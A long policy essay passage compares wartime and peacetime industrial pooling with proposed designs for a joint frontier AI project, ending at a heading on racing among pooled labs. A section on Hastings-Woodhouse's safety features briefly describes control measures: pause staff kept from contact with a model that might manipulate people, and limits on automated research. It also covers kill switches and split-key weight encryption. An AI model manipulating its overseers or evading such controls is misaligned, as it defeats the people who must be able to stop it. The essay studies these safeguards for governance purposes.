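British scientists had shown that penicillin could cure infections, but they could not produce it on a large scale during the war and turned to the United States for help. An Agriculture Department laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, made the early progress on production. Its results, along with government urging, helped convince drug companies that mass production was possible. Ten days after Pearl Harbor, several industry heads agreed to combine efforts with the government, universities and each other, according to MIT Technology Review. The National Library of Medicine's *Making Yellow Magic* notes that more than twenty companies eventually took part. They needed less pressure to join than the aircraft makers had, partly because a successful drug would obviously sell.

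They also kept more control over what they shared. Under the arrangement of December 1941, each company would continue its own research and report its progress to a federal committee, which could pass the results to other firms only with that company's permission. Merck and Squibb voluntarily went further, agreeing to work together in February 1942, and Pfizer joined them that September.

The public laboratory's discoveries were the easiest to share. Its staff tested moulds from many places and found the best one on a cantaloupe from a Peoria market, and manufacturers still use descendants of that strain. They also developed ways to grow the mould throughout a deep tank of liquid rather than only on the surface. Each firm's knowledge of how to run such a tank without contamination was more valuable commercially. Pfizer agreed to let competitors use its deep-tank methods, but has long maintained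 that none of them came close to matching its output. If so, the other companies lacked skills that Pfizer could not easily put in writing. Nobody measured how much the firms withheld, but the rules allowed them to withhold a great deal.

Federal agencies made most of the decisions about penicillin. The War Production Board and two wartime research bodies set policy on manufacturing and clinical testing, and the authorities tightly restricted civilian access, as *Penicillin and the American Public* describes.

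In June 1942, half a year after the companies had agreed to cooperate, the whole American supply of penicillin would have treated about ten patients. Output rose sharply when large plants opened. According to HistoryNet, annual production was 21 billion units in 1943, 1,633 billion in 1944 and 7,052 billion in 1945, a nearly eighty-fold increase from 1943 to 1944. By 1944 there was enough for the armed forces. Cooperation spread better strains and methods, but the firms also had to build the tanks, largely with their own money and some tax relief.

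After the war the companies quickly went back to competing. Penicillin became cheap because so many firms could make it, and several looked for antibiotics they could patent. Lederle introduced Aureomycin in 1948, and Pfizer followed with Terramycin in 1950. Drug makers therefore seem to have avoided the stagnation that Morris saw in rubber. They had given up less during the war, and the compulsory part of their cooperation ended when the war did.

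### The Manhattan Project

The army needed companies that could build and run enormous factories for a process that nobody had tried. In late 1942 it asked the chemical company DuPont to produce plutonium. DuPont's managers were reluctant because the work was outside their experience and could end in an explosion, and because a Senate inquiry in the 1930s had made the company notorious for its profits from the First World War. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the project, persuaded them mainly by appealing to the national interest.

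The terms removed most of DuPont's financial risk. The government paid all of the company's costs plus a fee of one dollar, covered its liability for accidents and kept the patents. DuPont insisted on leaving the business after the war. Other large firms, including Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman, ran plants that enriched uranium by different methods, and Chrysler made equipment for one of them.

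These companies shared little with each other. Groves allowed people to know only what their own task required, so an engineer at Tennessee Eastman did not need to know how DuPont's reactors worked. Scientists at the University of Chicago supplied DuPont with its reactor physics. The closest thing to a merger was the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, gathered scientists from many universities and got permission for them to discuss their work openly. They had been academic colleagues before the war and had no shareholders who might object.

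Groves made most of the important decisions, under a small committee and the secretary of war. Few members of Congress knew what they were paying for. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), officials eventually told a small group of legislators, who approved the money and kept the others quiet. Secrecy also hid the cost overruns, from a first estimate of $400 million to a final bill of about $2 billion. Nearly one in every thousand Americans worked for the project. It produced a test explosion in July 1945 and the two bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

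The Chicago physicists calculated that DuPont's first large reactor would need about 1,500 fuel channels, but the company's engineers wanted a margin for error and provided 2,004. When the reactor started in September 1944, it shut down within hours because xenon, a by-product of the reaction, was absorbing neutrons. The extra channels let DuPont overcome the problem without rebuilding the reactor. An outside company with different habits had corrected a mistake by the leading experts, although the mistake threatened the schedule more than anyone's safety.

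DuPont left in 1946, as agreed, and General Electric took over its plants. After a political fight, Congress transferred the whole enterprise to a civilian commission, which later added a second weapons laboratory to compete with Los Alamos. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, with help from spies inside the project.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The four programmes differed from each other, and all differed from frontier AI in ways that affect what a government could achieve by pooling.

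| | Aircraft | Rubber | Penicillin | Atomic bomb | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had the expertise at the start | Aircraft makers | Standard Oil and the tyre makers | British scientists, a federal laboratory and drug companies | University physicists | The labs |
| What the goal was | More planes | A known material in bulk | A known drug in bulk | A working bomb | No agreed definition |
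| Who paid | The government | The government | Mostly the companies | The government | Mostly private investors and customers |
| Whether a commercial market existed | Barely | Yes, but natural rubber was cheaper | Not yet, but firms expected one | No | Yes |
| Whether speed or safety came first | Speed | Speed | Speed | Speed | Depends on who designs the pool |

A precise goal made pooling much easier. Officials could count planes or weigh rubber, and they knew when they had enough. Before the companies agreed to cooperate on penicillin, everyone knew that it worked. There is no agreed test for AGI, or for whether a model is safe, so officials running a joint AI project could not easily tell whether a lab was contributing its best work.

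Expertise also matters because it determines who depends on whom. Officials in 1917 could threaten to take the Wright patent because anyone could read it. They could not have seized DuPont's engineering skill, and much of what a frontier lab knows is closer to that skill. The Genesis Mission is President Trump's programme to combine Energy Department resources with those of technology companies. A commentary on it in the South China Morning Post argues that the state has become a "mere tenant" in AI, whereas it clearly owned the Manhattan Project, even with contractors' help.

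Money may be the largest difference between the Manhattan Project and a forced merger of AI labs. The project took about 0.4 percent of American economic output in its most expensive year. The biggest technology companies are spending roughly five times that share on computing clusters in 2026. *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026) argues that political economy separates the two cases, and cites a colleague's remark that cancelling the bomb would not have crashed the stock market. A government that merged the labs would have to deal with investors who had paid for rapid growth. It could buy them out, at enormous cost, or let them keep a stake, which would give them a reason to oppose any slowdown.

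Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. Politicians use them freely, and the energy secretary, Chris Wright, has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She accepts that the comparison draws attention to the danger of giving enormous responsibility to one person, whether a president who can order a nuclear strike or a chief executive who can release a model. But a nuclear weapon does its harm directly, while a released model does harm later, when many people misuse it. Two experts she cites argue that nuclear weapons offer no parallel to releasing a powerful general technology to the public. She wants the government to have time to deal with such threats, and a crash programme would be poorly suited to providing it.

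Her distinction is a problem for supporters of a merger. The Manhattan Project supplied its bombs to only one customer. A joint AI project would spread the same risks as separate labs do if it kept selling its models, and would lose the revenue that now pays for much of the work if it stopped.

The best reply to Gibbons is that an analogy can be useful even if the two technologies are different. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, reaches this conclusion about policy lessons in general. The army persuaded DuPont to take on dangerous work for a dollar, and secrecy hid a fivefold overrun. How these things happened is a matter of organisation, and would be just as relevant if the project had built something harmless. People's motives can also be similar. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) examined Richard Rhodes's history of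 the bomb to learn why scientists kept working on something so dangerous, and found reasons "eerily similar" to those that AI developers give today.

This reply is right, but it only supports using the wartime cases to study contracts, secrecy and incentives. It doesn't support the common assumption that, because a single project built the bomb, a single project would make AI safer.

The four programmes are weak evidence on that question. Officials created all of them to produce something quickly, and judged them by how much they produced. None was responsible for deciding whether to stop, or for holding back a product until it was safe. The record contains little evidence, and it is mixed. The DH-4 gained a reputation as a "flaming coffin", for reasons unrelated to pooled patents. The Manhattan Project's physicists checked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded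 that it could not.

They were less successful at reconsidering the project itself. Many of them had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944 American intelligence had established that Germany was not close to building one, but the work continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, is the only scientist known to have left for that reason.

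## Government-backed consortia in peacetime

Most of the wartime pools had one main buyer and an emergency that everyone recognised. In peacetime, companies that share research still compete for the same customers, as AI labs would. Governments have often encouraged this sharing through research consortia, in which several firms pay for joint work and use the results.

Pressure alone has not always made rivals cooperate. In 1971 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) forced the country's six computer makers into three pairs to compete with IBM. According to Sakakibara's *From Imitation to Innovation* (1983), the partners worked together little in production or sales, and the six firms remained largely independent.

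### Japan's VLSI project

In 1975 leaders of Japan's governing party proposed a laboratory where rival companies would work side by side. They expected IBM to launch a computer built on very large-scale integrated (VLSI) circuits, chips that held far more components than existing ones. The companies feared losing their independence, and the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) expected strong resistance. But the firms could get subsidies only if they took part, so Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba joined.

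The project ran from 1976 to 1980 and cost about 70 billion yen ($288 million). Sakakibara puts the government's share, provided as interest-free loans, at 43 percent, while the National Academies' *"Hybrid" Organizations* puts it at 60 percent. The firms did most of the research in their own laboratories. About 100 researchers worked in the shared laboratory on what the project called "common and basic" technology, such as purer silicon and ways of drawing finer circuit lines. The firms kept the applied work, which was closer to their products, in two groups of company laboratories, and little information passed between these sites.

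Researchers in the shared laboratory nevertheless accounted for about half of the project's more than one thousand patent applications. Inventors from different companies jointly filed only 16 percent of the applications. The shared laboratory may have been unusually productive, but the firms may also have preferred to keep what they learned in their own laboratories secret, since a patent application reveals the invention.

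Cooperation in the shared laboratory took a lot of effort. The companies argued for about a year over research topics and for half a year over where to put the building. Yasuo Tarui, the government engineer who ran the laboratory, chose the researchers himself, asked their employers to lend them, and put people from different companies on each team. The employers continued to evaluate their own researchers, which reassured those who worried about losing touch with their firms. Masato Nebashi, a retired MITI official who managed the project, said that all he did for four years was "to drink with them as frequently as I could".

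Even so, observers cited by the National Academies thought that the project had trouble attracting the firms' best researchers, because the goal of catching up with IBM was too near-term to interest them. Company insiders quoted in *VLSI Revisited* (Sigurdson 2004) complained that the researchers had little support from their firms' business departments. Some argued that only the makers of manufacturing equipment had benefited.

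Japanese firms overtook the Americans, holding 53 percent of the world chip market in 1989 against 37 percent for the United States. It is hard to say how much of this the project caused, because the firms were also good at quality control and could pay for new factories with profits from their other businesses. One of the project's main bets, on electron beams for drawing circuits, was wrong or at least premature. Optical methods kept improving, and the industry did not need a replacement in the 1980s. This and American complaints about unfair subsidies weakened the case for a second stage.

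### SEMATECH

The VLSI project alarmed American chip makers, and in 1987 they began to form a consortium of their own. SEMATECH, short for semiconductor manufacturing technology, soon had 14 members, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments. The Defense Department paid about half of its annual budget of roughly $200 million. Each member contributed 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. More than half of the 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas, were on loan from members for 6 to 30 months.

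SEMATECH's members at first planned to improve their manufacturing processes together. They changed course in the second year because they did not want to show each other the process technologies on which their sales depended, according to *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998). SEMATECH turned instead to the companies that supplied chip-making machines. A better machine helped every member without revealing how any of them used it. Contracts with suppliers rose from about 20 percent of SEMATECH's budget in 1988 to more than 60 percent in 1991. The suppliers then worried that their own secrets would leak to competitors, so SEMATECH moved most equipment projects to the suppliers' sites.

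Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had moved away from developing advanced processes and now gave cash to equipment companies. Some smaller firms never joined. Executives at Cypress Semiconductor and others said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tried to measure what membership did to a firm's research spending. If SEMATECH committed its members to research that each would otherwise have left to someone else, their spending should have risen. If it saved them from duplicating each other's work, their spending should have fallen. They described a member's useful research like this:

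effective research = own research + (1 + λ) × θ × all members' contributions

The government matched members' contributions to SEMATECH dollar for dollar. With 14 equal members each paying 1 percent of sales, the total research budget equaled 28 percent of one member's sales. If a dollar of SEMATECH research was worth θ dollars of a firm's own research, the consortium's research was worth 28θ percent of sales to each member. A member could cut its own research by that amount and keep its effective research constant. After paying its dues, it would spend 28θ − 1 percent of sales less in total.

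To measure the actual change, Irwin and Klenow used the accounts of 71 American firms, six of them SEMATECH members, from 1970 to 1993. They compared research spending as a share of sales at member and non-member firms, adjusting for each firm's usual level, its spending in the previous year, its age, and industry-wide changes. Membership was associated with a drop in research spending equal to 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales. They took 1.4 percent as typical and applied it to the members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion to estimate a saving of about $300 million a year.

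In their model, a fall of that size means that θ was about 0.09, so each dollar SEMATECH spent would have replaced about 9 cents of research at each member, or $1.20 across all 14. The saving is real but modest. If every member had found the joint work as useful as its own, a dollar would have replaced $14.

The estimate is fragile. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the results. One published figure, a fall of about 1 percent of sales, should have been a hundredth of that. After they added 46 firms and five years of data, the estimates still changed a great deal with the choice of firms and periods. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat. They also objected to the assumption that joint research simply replaces a firm's own. Joint research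 could make preliminary work cheaper and further projects worth starting, which might lead a firm to spend more.

Flamm and Wang thought the best evidence of SEMATECH's value was that most members kept paying after federal support ended in 1996. By then the government had contributed roughly $850 million. The consortium next helped to organise a worldwide move to larger silicon wafers, which showed that when a whole industry follows one forecast, few firms are prepared for a different outcome. Chip makers agreed a timetable and pressed their suppliers to meet it, but demand fell and existing factories improved faster than expected. Ham and colleagues found that the suppliers who had tried hardest to keep to the schedule suffered most. Some of them had spent $25 million or more on a single tool.

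### RCA and Intelsat

Governments have also helped to create permanent organisations that pooled technology or money. In 1919 General Electric was about to sell its long-distance radio transmitters to the British Marconi company, which dominated international radio. US Navy officers wanted to keep the technology under American control and persuaded General Electric to break off the deal. General Electric then bought Marconi's American business and used it to form the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). RCA's rules limited foreign ownership to 20 percent and let a government representative attend board meetings.

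Conflicting patents still kept any one company from legally building the best radio equipment. During the war the Navy had protected manufacturers from patent suits, and in January 1920 it urged them to settle their differences. By 1921 General Electric, AT&T, Westinghouse and the United Fruit Company, which used radio to direct its banana ships, had licensed about 2,000 patents to each other and become shareholders in RCA. They also divided the market. General Electric and Westinghouse made radio receivers, RCA sold them, and AT&T took most of the business in transmitters and radio telephony.

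The agreements ended the deadlock, but other radio makers now needed licences from a group that competed with them. The Justice Department filed an antitrust suit in 1930. A 1932 settlement required General Electric and Westinghouse to give up their RCA shares, breaking up an arrangement that the navy had promoted 13 years earlier.

Members of Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, pooled money and decision-making more than inventions. The United States and other Western countries founded it in 1964 to build a worldwide communications network. Each member's share of the votes equaled its share of the investment. The American member, a private company called Comsat that Congress had created for this role, began with 61 percent and managed the system. On important matters, Comsat needed support from members with at least another 12.5 percent, so it could block a decision but not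 make one alone.

Under Intelsat's founding agreement, the American share could not fall below 50.6 percent however many countries joined. Other members resented this, and a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 linked shares to each country's use of the network and capped any member's vote at 40 percent. As other countries' traffic grew, the American share fell to about a quarter in the 1980s. Intelsat appeals to people designing joint AI projects because it gave the leading country control at the start and let others gain influence later.

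Intelsat also had an easier task than a merger of AI labs would. Most members were national telephone monopolies that did not compete with each other at home, so they had little reason to withhold anything. They did object to outside competition. When France and West Germany needed an American rocket to launch their Symphonie satellite in 1974, the United States agreed only on condition that they not use the satellite to compete commercially with Intelsat.

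### Why patent pools and consortia produced different results

Individual cases cannot show what would have happened without pooling, so economists have tried to find out by comparing many firms and technologies, usually measuring innovation by patents. Their findings on patent pools are mostly discouraging. In *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation*, Lampe and Moser (2016) studied pools in 20 American industries in the 1930s, when regulators tolerated them as part of the New Deal. Each additional patent in a pool was associated with a 14 percent decline in patenting in the fields the pool covered, relative to related fields outside it.

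An earlier version of the research, Lampe and Moser's *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, found that patenting declined by 16 percent after the creation of a pool, mainly in fields where competing firms had pooled substitute technologies. A firm that can use its rival's solution has less reason to look for a better one.

Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, because members of a pool may feel less need to file them. In another paper called *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, Lampe and Moser (2009) studied the first American pool, which sewing-machine makers ran from 1856 to 1877. They counted patents and also measured how many stitches a machine could sew per minute. By both measures, progress slowed when the pool began and resumed only after it ended.

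Research on Japanese consortia is more favourable. By May 1988, Japanese companies had formed 107 engineering research associations like the one behind the VLSI project, according to Hane (1990) in *Government-Promoted Collective Research and Development in Japan*. In *Japanese Research Consortia*, Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997) used data on individual firms and 145 government-sponsored consortia. They found that participating firms often spent more on research and got more out of it, even after allowing for the possibility that productive firms were more likely to join. Part of the gain came from knowledge passed between members.

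In a second study, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara counted members' patents in each consortium's target technology before, during and after the project. Consortia did better when members had more to learn from each other and when they concentrated on basic research. They did worse when members competed closely in the market, although this effect was weak.

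The two bodies of research conflict less than they seem to. A patent pool gives rivals access to finished inventions, often including ones they would otherwise have tried to beat. A research consortium usually works on an earlier stage, and each member still has to turn the results into a better product than the other members'. Both bodies of research suggest that pooling works worse among firms that are trying to replace each other's products.

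Unlike the pools, the Japanese consortia also came with public money, and members could write off three-quarters of the cost of experimental equipment within three years. These subsidies probably produced some of the extra research. Officials also tended to choose promising fields for consortia, whereas companies may form pools when a technology has matured and patenting would have slowed anyway. The comparisons with related fields reduce this selection problem for pools but may not remove it.

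### When firms shared their best work

Firms mainly shared things that a rival could not use against them. Japanese companies cooperated on silicon, and American companies on suppliers' machines, because everyone needed these and nobody won customers by having a secret version. They protected their product designs and manufacturing processes. An AI lab's closest equivalent to a manufacturing process is the methods it uses to train its best models. A government that ordered labs to share those methods would be demanding the kind of information that SEMATECH's members refused to share with each other, even though the US government paid half the cost.

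Who chose the staff also mattered. Tarui picked researchers by name, but most consortia depend on whomever their members are willing to send. A firm that lends its best engineer loses that person's work for a year or more, and its competitors get part of the benefit, so it has an incentive to send someone less valuable. Large firms can more easily lend their best engineers, since they have other good ones and more influence over what the consortium does.

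The evidence on deadlines and goals is less consistent. Sakakibara thought that a known rival and a fixed end date helped the VLSI researchers concentrate, but the short-term goal may also have discouraged the best of them. Later Japanese laboratories with more distant aims had franker discussions, according to the National Academies. But long-term goals did not guarantee cooperation either. In the 1980s MITI sponsored two ambitious computer projects, one on supercomputers and one on machines that could reason, and Ham and colleagues judge that neither was very successful. Companies resisted both projects, partly because they had become rich enough to do without MITI's money.

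## Proposed designs for a joint AI project

Most designs for a joint AI project would move the training of frontier models from the labs into the project. The labs would therefore give up more than the members of SEMATECH and the VLSI project, who kept making their own chips. The designs differ over who would have to join, what they would pool, who would own and use the result, and whether a lab outside the project could still train a frontier model.

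### A national project

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 that would include a merger of the leading labs. He expected the labs to join "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), citing as precedent the safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Labs that joined this way would be agreeing under pressure, even if not under open threat.

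Aschenbrenner thought cloud companies, labs and the government could form a joint venture through defence contracts, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon, without the government having to employ the researchers. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He also wanted to involve close allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea. The government would keep the military uses. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

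Aschenbrenner did not specify who would own the models or what would happen to a lab that declined to merge. Such a lab would struggle to keep up even if nobody banned it, because the project would be using every chip it could find. He presented the merger mainly as a prediction, though he also called the project the only sane option. As of December 2026, the labs are still separate.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional commission, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as Hastings-Woodhouse quotes it in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). It wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give their supplies the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act. The commission did not ask for a merger, so several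 labs could take such contracts and keep competing, perhaps harder than before.

Neither proposal explained in much detail how to run the project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) drew on a year's work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including lab executives and people who had run cyber operations for governments. It warned that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

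### Seven safety features for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse starts from a scenario in which the US government has already brought AGI development under its direct control. She takes no position on whether it should do so. She notes that the government might not have to ban outside labs, because it could use the Defense Production Act to claim the computing power they need, although experts dispute whether that would work.

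Her report refers to four priorities for such a project but names only three. The project's leaders should keep assessing how hard it is to align advanced AI, or make it behave as its developers intend. They should remain able to abandon the rush to AGI if the evidence no longer supports it. They should also plan from the start for what happens after AGI, including how to use their advantage without violence and without provoking an attack. The seven safety features are the means of acting on these priorities.

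Information escalation would get bad news from engineers to the leadership quickly. Teams would report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability, and each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. Urgent warnings would use something like CRITIC, a government system that in its first year cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. An engineer who objected to a decision could appeal anonymously to an expert panel through a representative.

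Under the pause protocols, any technical employee could stop a training run. A designated colleague would carry out the order and have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might have to justify the pause within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse compares the employees' power to the system in Toyota's factories, where any worker on the production line can stop it. She accepts that a saboteur could abuse this power, but thinks the need for senior approval would limit the damage.

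Work would also stop at fixed checkpoints, even if nobody had raised an alarm. These would come before and after pre-training (the first and traditionally largest stage of training), before staff used the model internally, and before it gained access to new systems. To continue, the team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe enough.

In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, a board of civilian experts would need a supermajority to let the work proceed. She models the board partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members the president nominates and the Senate confirms, with no more than three from one party. That body can only make recommendations to the Energy Department, but Congress would give her board the power to forbid a training run. Her board would rule only on technical safety and leave strategic uses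 of AI to others, to keep it from becoming too powerful.

She proposes separate teams for auditing and risk monitoring. Auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general, would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. At each checkpoint, the risk monitors would estimate the probability of a catastrophe. They would not help decide how to respond, because people who want a project to continue may underestimate its dangers.

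The geopolitics division would track foreign AI programmes, especially China's. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate it from the developers because they could exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. The division would also prepare detailed plans for five crises: an American pause, a threat of war, a Chinese AGI, the theft of model weights, and an attempt by insiders to seize power.

If the United States and China ever agreed to slow AI development, each would want proof that the other had complied. A verification project, probably in one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, would develop the tools to provide it. One such tool could be a chip that runs only with a valid licence, or one that cannot connect to enough other chips to train a frontier model. This work could take place outside the secret core of the joint project and include foreign researchers.

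The last feature is a plan for automated research. If AI systems made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. The project would therefore limit how much its models could speed up their own development. It would also prepare a list of safety research for the models to do.

These rules would slow the project considerably. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model far more capable than today's, so a project that followed her checkpoints would probably have to pause, which she thinks it should accept. A government that had merged the labs to beat China might not accept a pause, and would have good reason to weaken the board before its first meeting.

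### A project owned by several countries

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a design in which no country could make the most important decisions alone. The design follows Intelsat, where votes depended on investment. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to chip production. Large companies and other countries, including China, could buy in later. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join.

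The project would hire one or more labs and own the models they built. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the labs would otherwise attempt. That would bring AGI sooner, but Forethought would accept this in exchange for a lead big enough to let the project slow down at critical moments.

Member countries would agree to ban frontier training outside the project, so a lab without a contract would face pressure from its own government. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* is slightly looser. It would allow outsiders to train a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations if the organisation approved and could verify that they were not teaching the model to automate AI research. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about half that many in 2025, so the limit, which the organisation could change,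 would probably already apply to some newer models.

Countries that stayed out but respected the limit would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off all AI-related trade with countries that did not respect the limit.

Voting power would depend on equity. The United States would hold 52 percent, the other eight founders 15 percent between them, and countries in good standing 10 percent. Later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies and individuals would get no votes. With its majority, the United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as which lab to hire and when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five other founders.

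The founders' consent is essential to this design. If companies bought the entire 23 percent, only 77 percent of the equity would carry votes, and the American share of the votes would be 52/77, or 67.5 percent, just over two-thirds. The draft treaty requires the two-thirds vote but not the founders' consent, so on this reading the United States could make every major decision alone. A real treaty would have to restore the consent requirement or count the non-voting shares in the total.

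Forethought also proposes physical checks on the United States. Half the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member could shut down the data centres. The organisation would encrypt the model weights and divide them so that six of the nine founders had to cooperate to unlock them. One way to do this, Shamir's secret sharing, hides the key as the value of a polynomial at zero and gives each founder one other point on the curve. The polynomial has degree five, so any six founders can combine their points to recover the key, but five can learn nothing about it. This protects only stored weights, since someone has to unlock a model to run it.

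The writer describes the note as work in progress and doubts that Washington would accept the kill switches. He has also become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because he now gives more weight to the possibility that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

### A company that buys its rivals

Governments could also let one company absorb the others. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) describes a publicly traded "AGI Corp" that would buy competing labs while the US government waived antitrust enforcement. Officials could subsidise AGI Corp and restrict its competitors' access to advanced chips. The other labs could refuse an offer, but they would know that their position was likely to worsen.

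Under Bostrom's proposal, investors around the world, including foreign governments, could buy shares in the company, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. Some shares would carry far more votes than others. The company would decide who could buy its products, within American law, and the US government would promise not to nationalise it. Bostrom reasons that property rights are older and sturdier than any institution invented for AGI, and that a rival government with a stake in the company would have less reason to race against it. He concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but argues that they would have even less in a purely American project.

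Bostrom's model could work with one company or with several competing ones. Having several would be close to the present situation.

### Pooling only pre-training

A narrower design would pool only pre-training. A single body would do all of it and supply the resulting base model to every participating company on equal terms. The companies would hand over their largest clusters and the staff who run them, but keep their customers and post-training methods. They would compete on the products they made from the shared model.

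Sharing a base model would remove one important reason to race. Currently, a lab that builds a better base model than its rivals can use it to improve all its products. If every company received the same base model, none could gain by rushing the largest training runs. The shared body could also delay the next model for all of them, so none would lose customers by waiting. SEMATECH's members divided their work similarly when they cooperated on suppliers' machines and competed in how they used them.

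But the companies would still want to get ahead, and later training would be the obvious way to do it, so they would move their money and best researchers there. How much this mattered would depend on how much computing power the later stages used.

For a long time, AI developers used very little computing power for training after pre-training. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.66 million chip-hours of pre-training and only 5,000 of later training. It then used roughly 147,000 chip-hours to turn V3 into R1, a model trained to reason through problems. In July 2025, xAI indicated that Grok 4 had used about as much computing power in later training as in pre-training.

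If later training uses 5 percent as much computing power as pre-training, roughly the proportion for R1, a company that quadruples its later training increases the total by only 14 percent. If the two stages use equal amounts, as with Grok 4, quadrupling later training increases the total by 150 percent. Total computing power is a rough guide to ability, but in the second case a body that controlled only pre-training would clearly have much less influence over how capable the models became.

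The boundary is also easy to evade. A company could train the base model on trillions more words and call it product development. The shared body could respond by limiting the computing power of every training run, or by requiring companies to do their later training on the body's machines. Either rule would work better than a boundary based on the name of the stage. But under either rule, the body would supervise most of what the design was supposed to leave to the companies, though they could still choose their own methods and products.

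### Altman's three outcomes and OpenAI's old promise

The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in October 2026 Sam Altman told OpenAI employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. One was an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would enforce safety rules on separate labs. Altman preferred this proposal, according to The News International's summary of the report, *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026).

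He called the second the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had suggested an AI version of CERN, the European physics laboratory. The main labs would either merge or channel their research through one international consortium that supplied models to participating countries. A merger would end the labs' independence, while a consortium might leave them as separate companies.

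In the third outcome, one developer builds AI that can improve itself, becomes overwhelmingly rich and uses its power to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips its rivals need. Altman named this the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and called it "terrible". But he also told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors.

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The company would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This cooperation would be voluntary, with no state involved, and OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough to deserve help. Two labs that were about level, as OpenAI and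 Anthropic are now, could each conclude that the other should do the assisting.

OpenAI has not acted on the promise and still competes with every other leading lab. Its leaders have more recently favoured arrangements that would keep it independent. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in 2023, suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. In June 2026 Altman and Jakub Pachocki, who leads OpenAI's research, called for an international body to coordinate the main AI efforts and slow them down if necessary.

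### The designs side by side

Most of these designs would make it difficult or illegal for an outside lab to train a frontier model. Several leave open who would own the models.

| Design | Who joins, and under what pressure | What they pool | Who owns the result | Who may use it | Labs outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's merger | Leading Western labs and cloud companies, under government pressure | Staff, chips, algorithms and weights | Left open | The government first; companies later for civilian products | Left open, but short of chips |
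| The commission's programme | Companies that accept federal contracts | Nothing necessarily | Left open | Left open | Free to continue, with lower priority for supplies |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's centralised project | The labs, after the government takes control | All AGI development | The government, in effect | The government decides | Possibly unable to get enough chips |
| Forethought's international project | Countries and large companies by choice; labs hired by contract | Money, chips and authority over training | The international organisation | Members and countries in good standing | Banned from most frontier training |
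| Bostrom's AGI Corp | Labs that sell to it, with official pressure on those that refuse | Everything the purchased labs have | Shareholders worldwide | Customers, within the law | Legal, but at a growing disadvantage |
| Shared pre-training | All participating labs, probably by order | Large clusters, pre-training staff and base models | The shared body owns base models; companies own products | Participating companies and their customers | Would need a ban, or they could train rival base models |
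| The "Demis plan" | The main labs; pressure unspecified | Whole labs, or only their research | Left open | Participating countries | Left open |

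## Racing among the pooled labs

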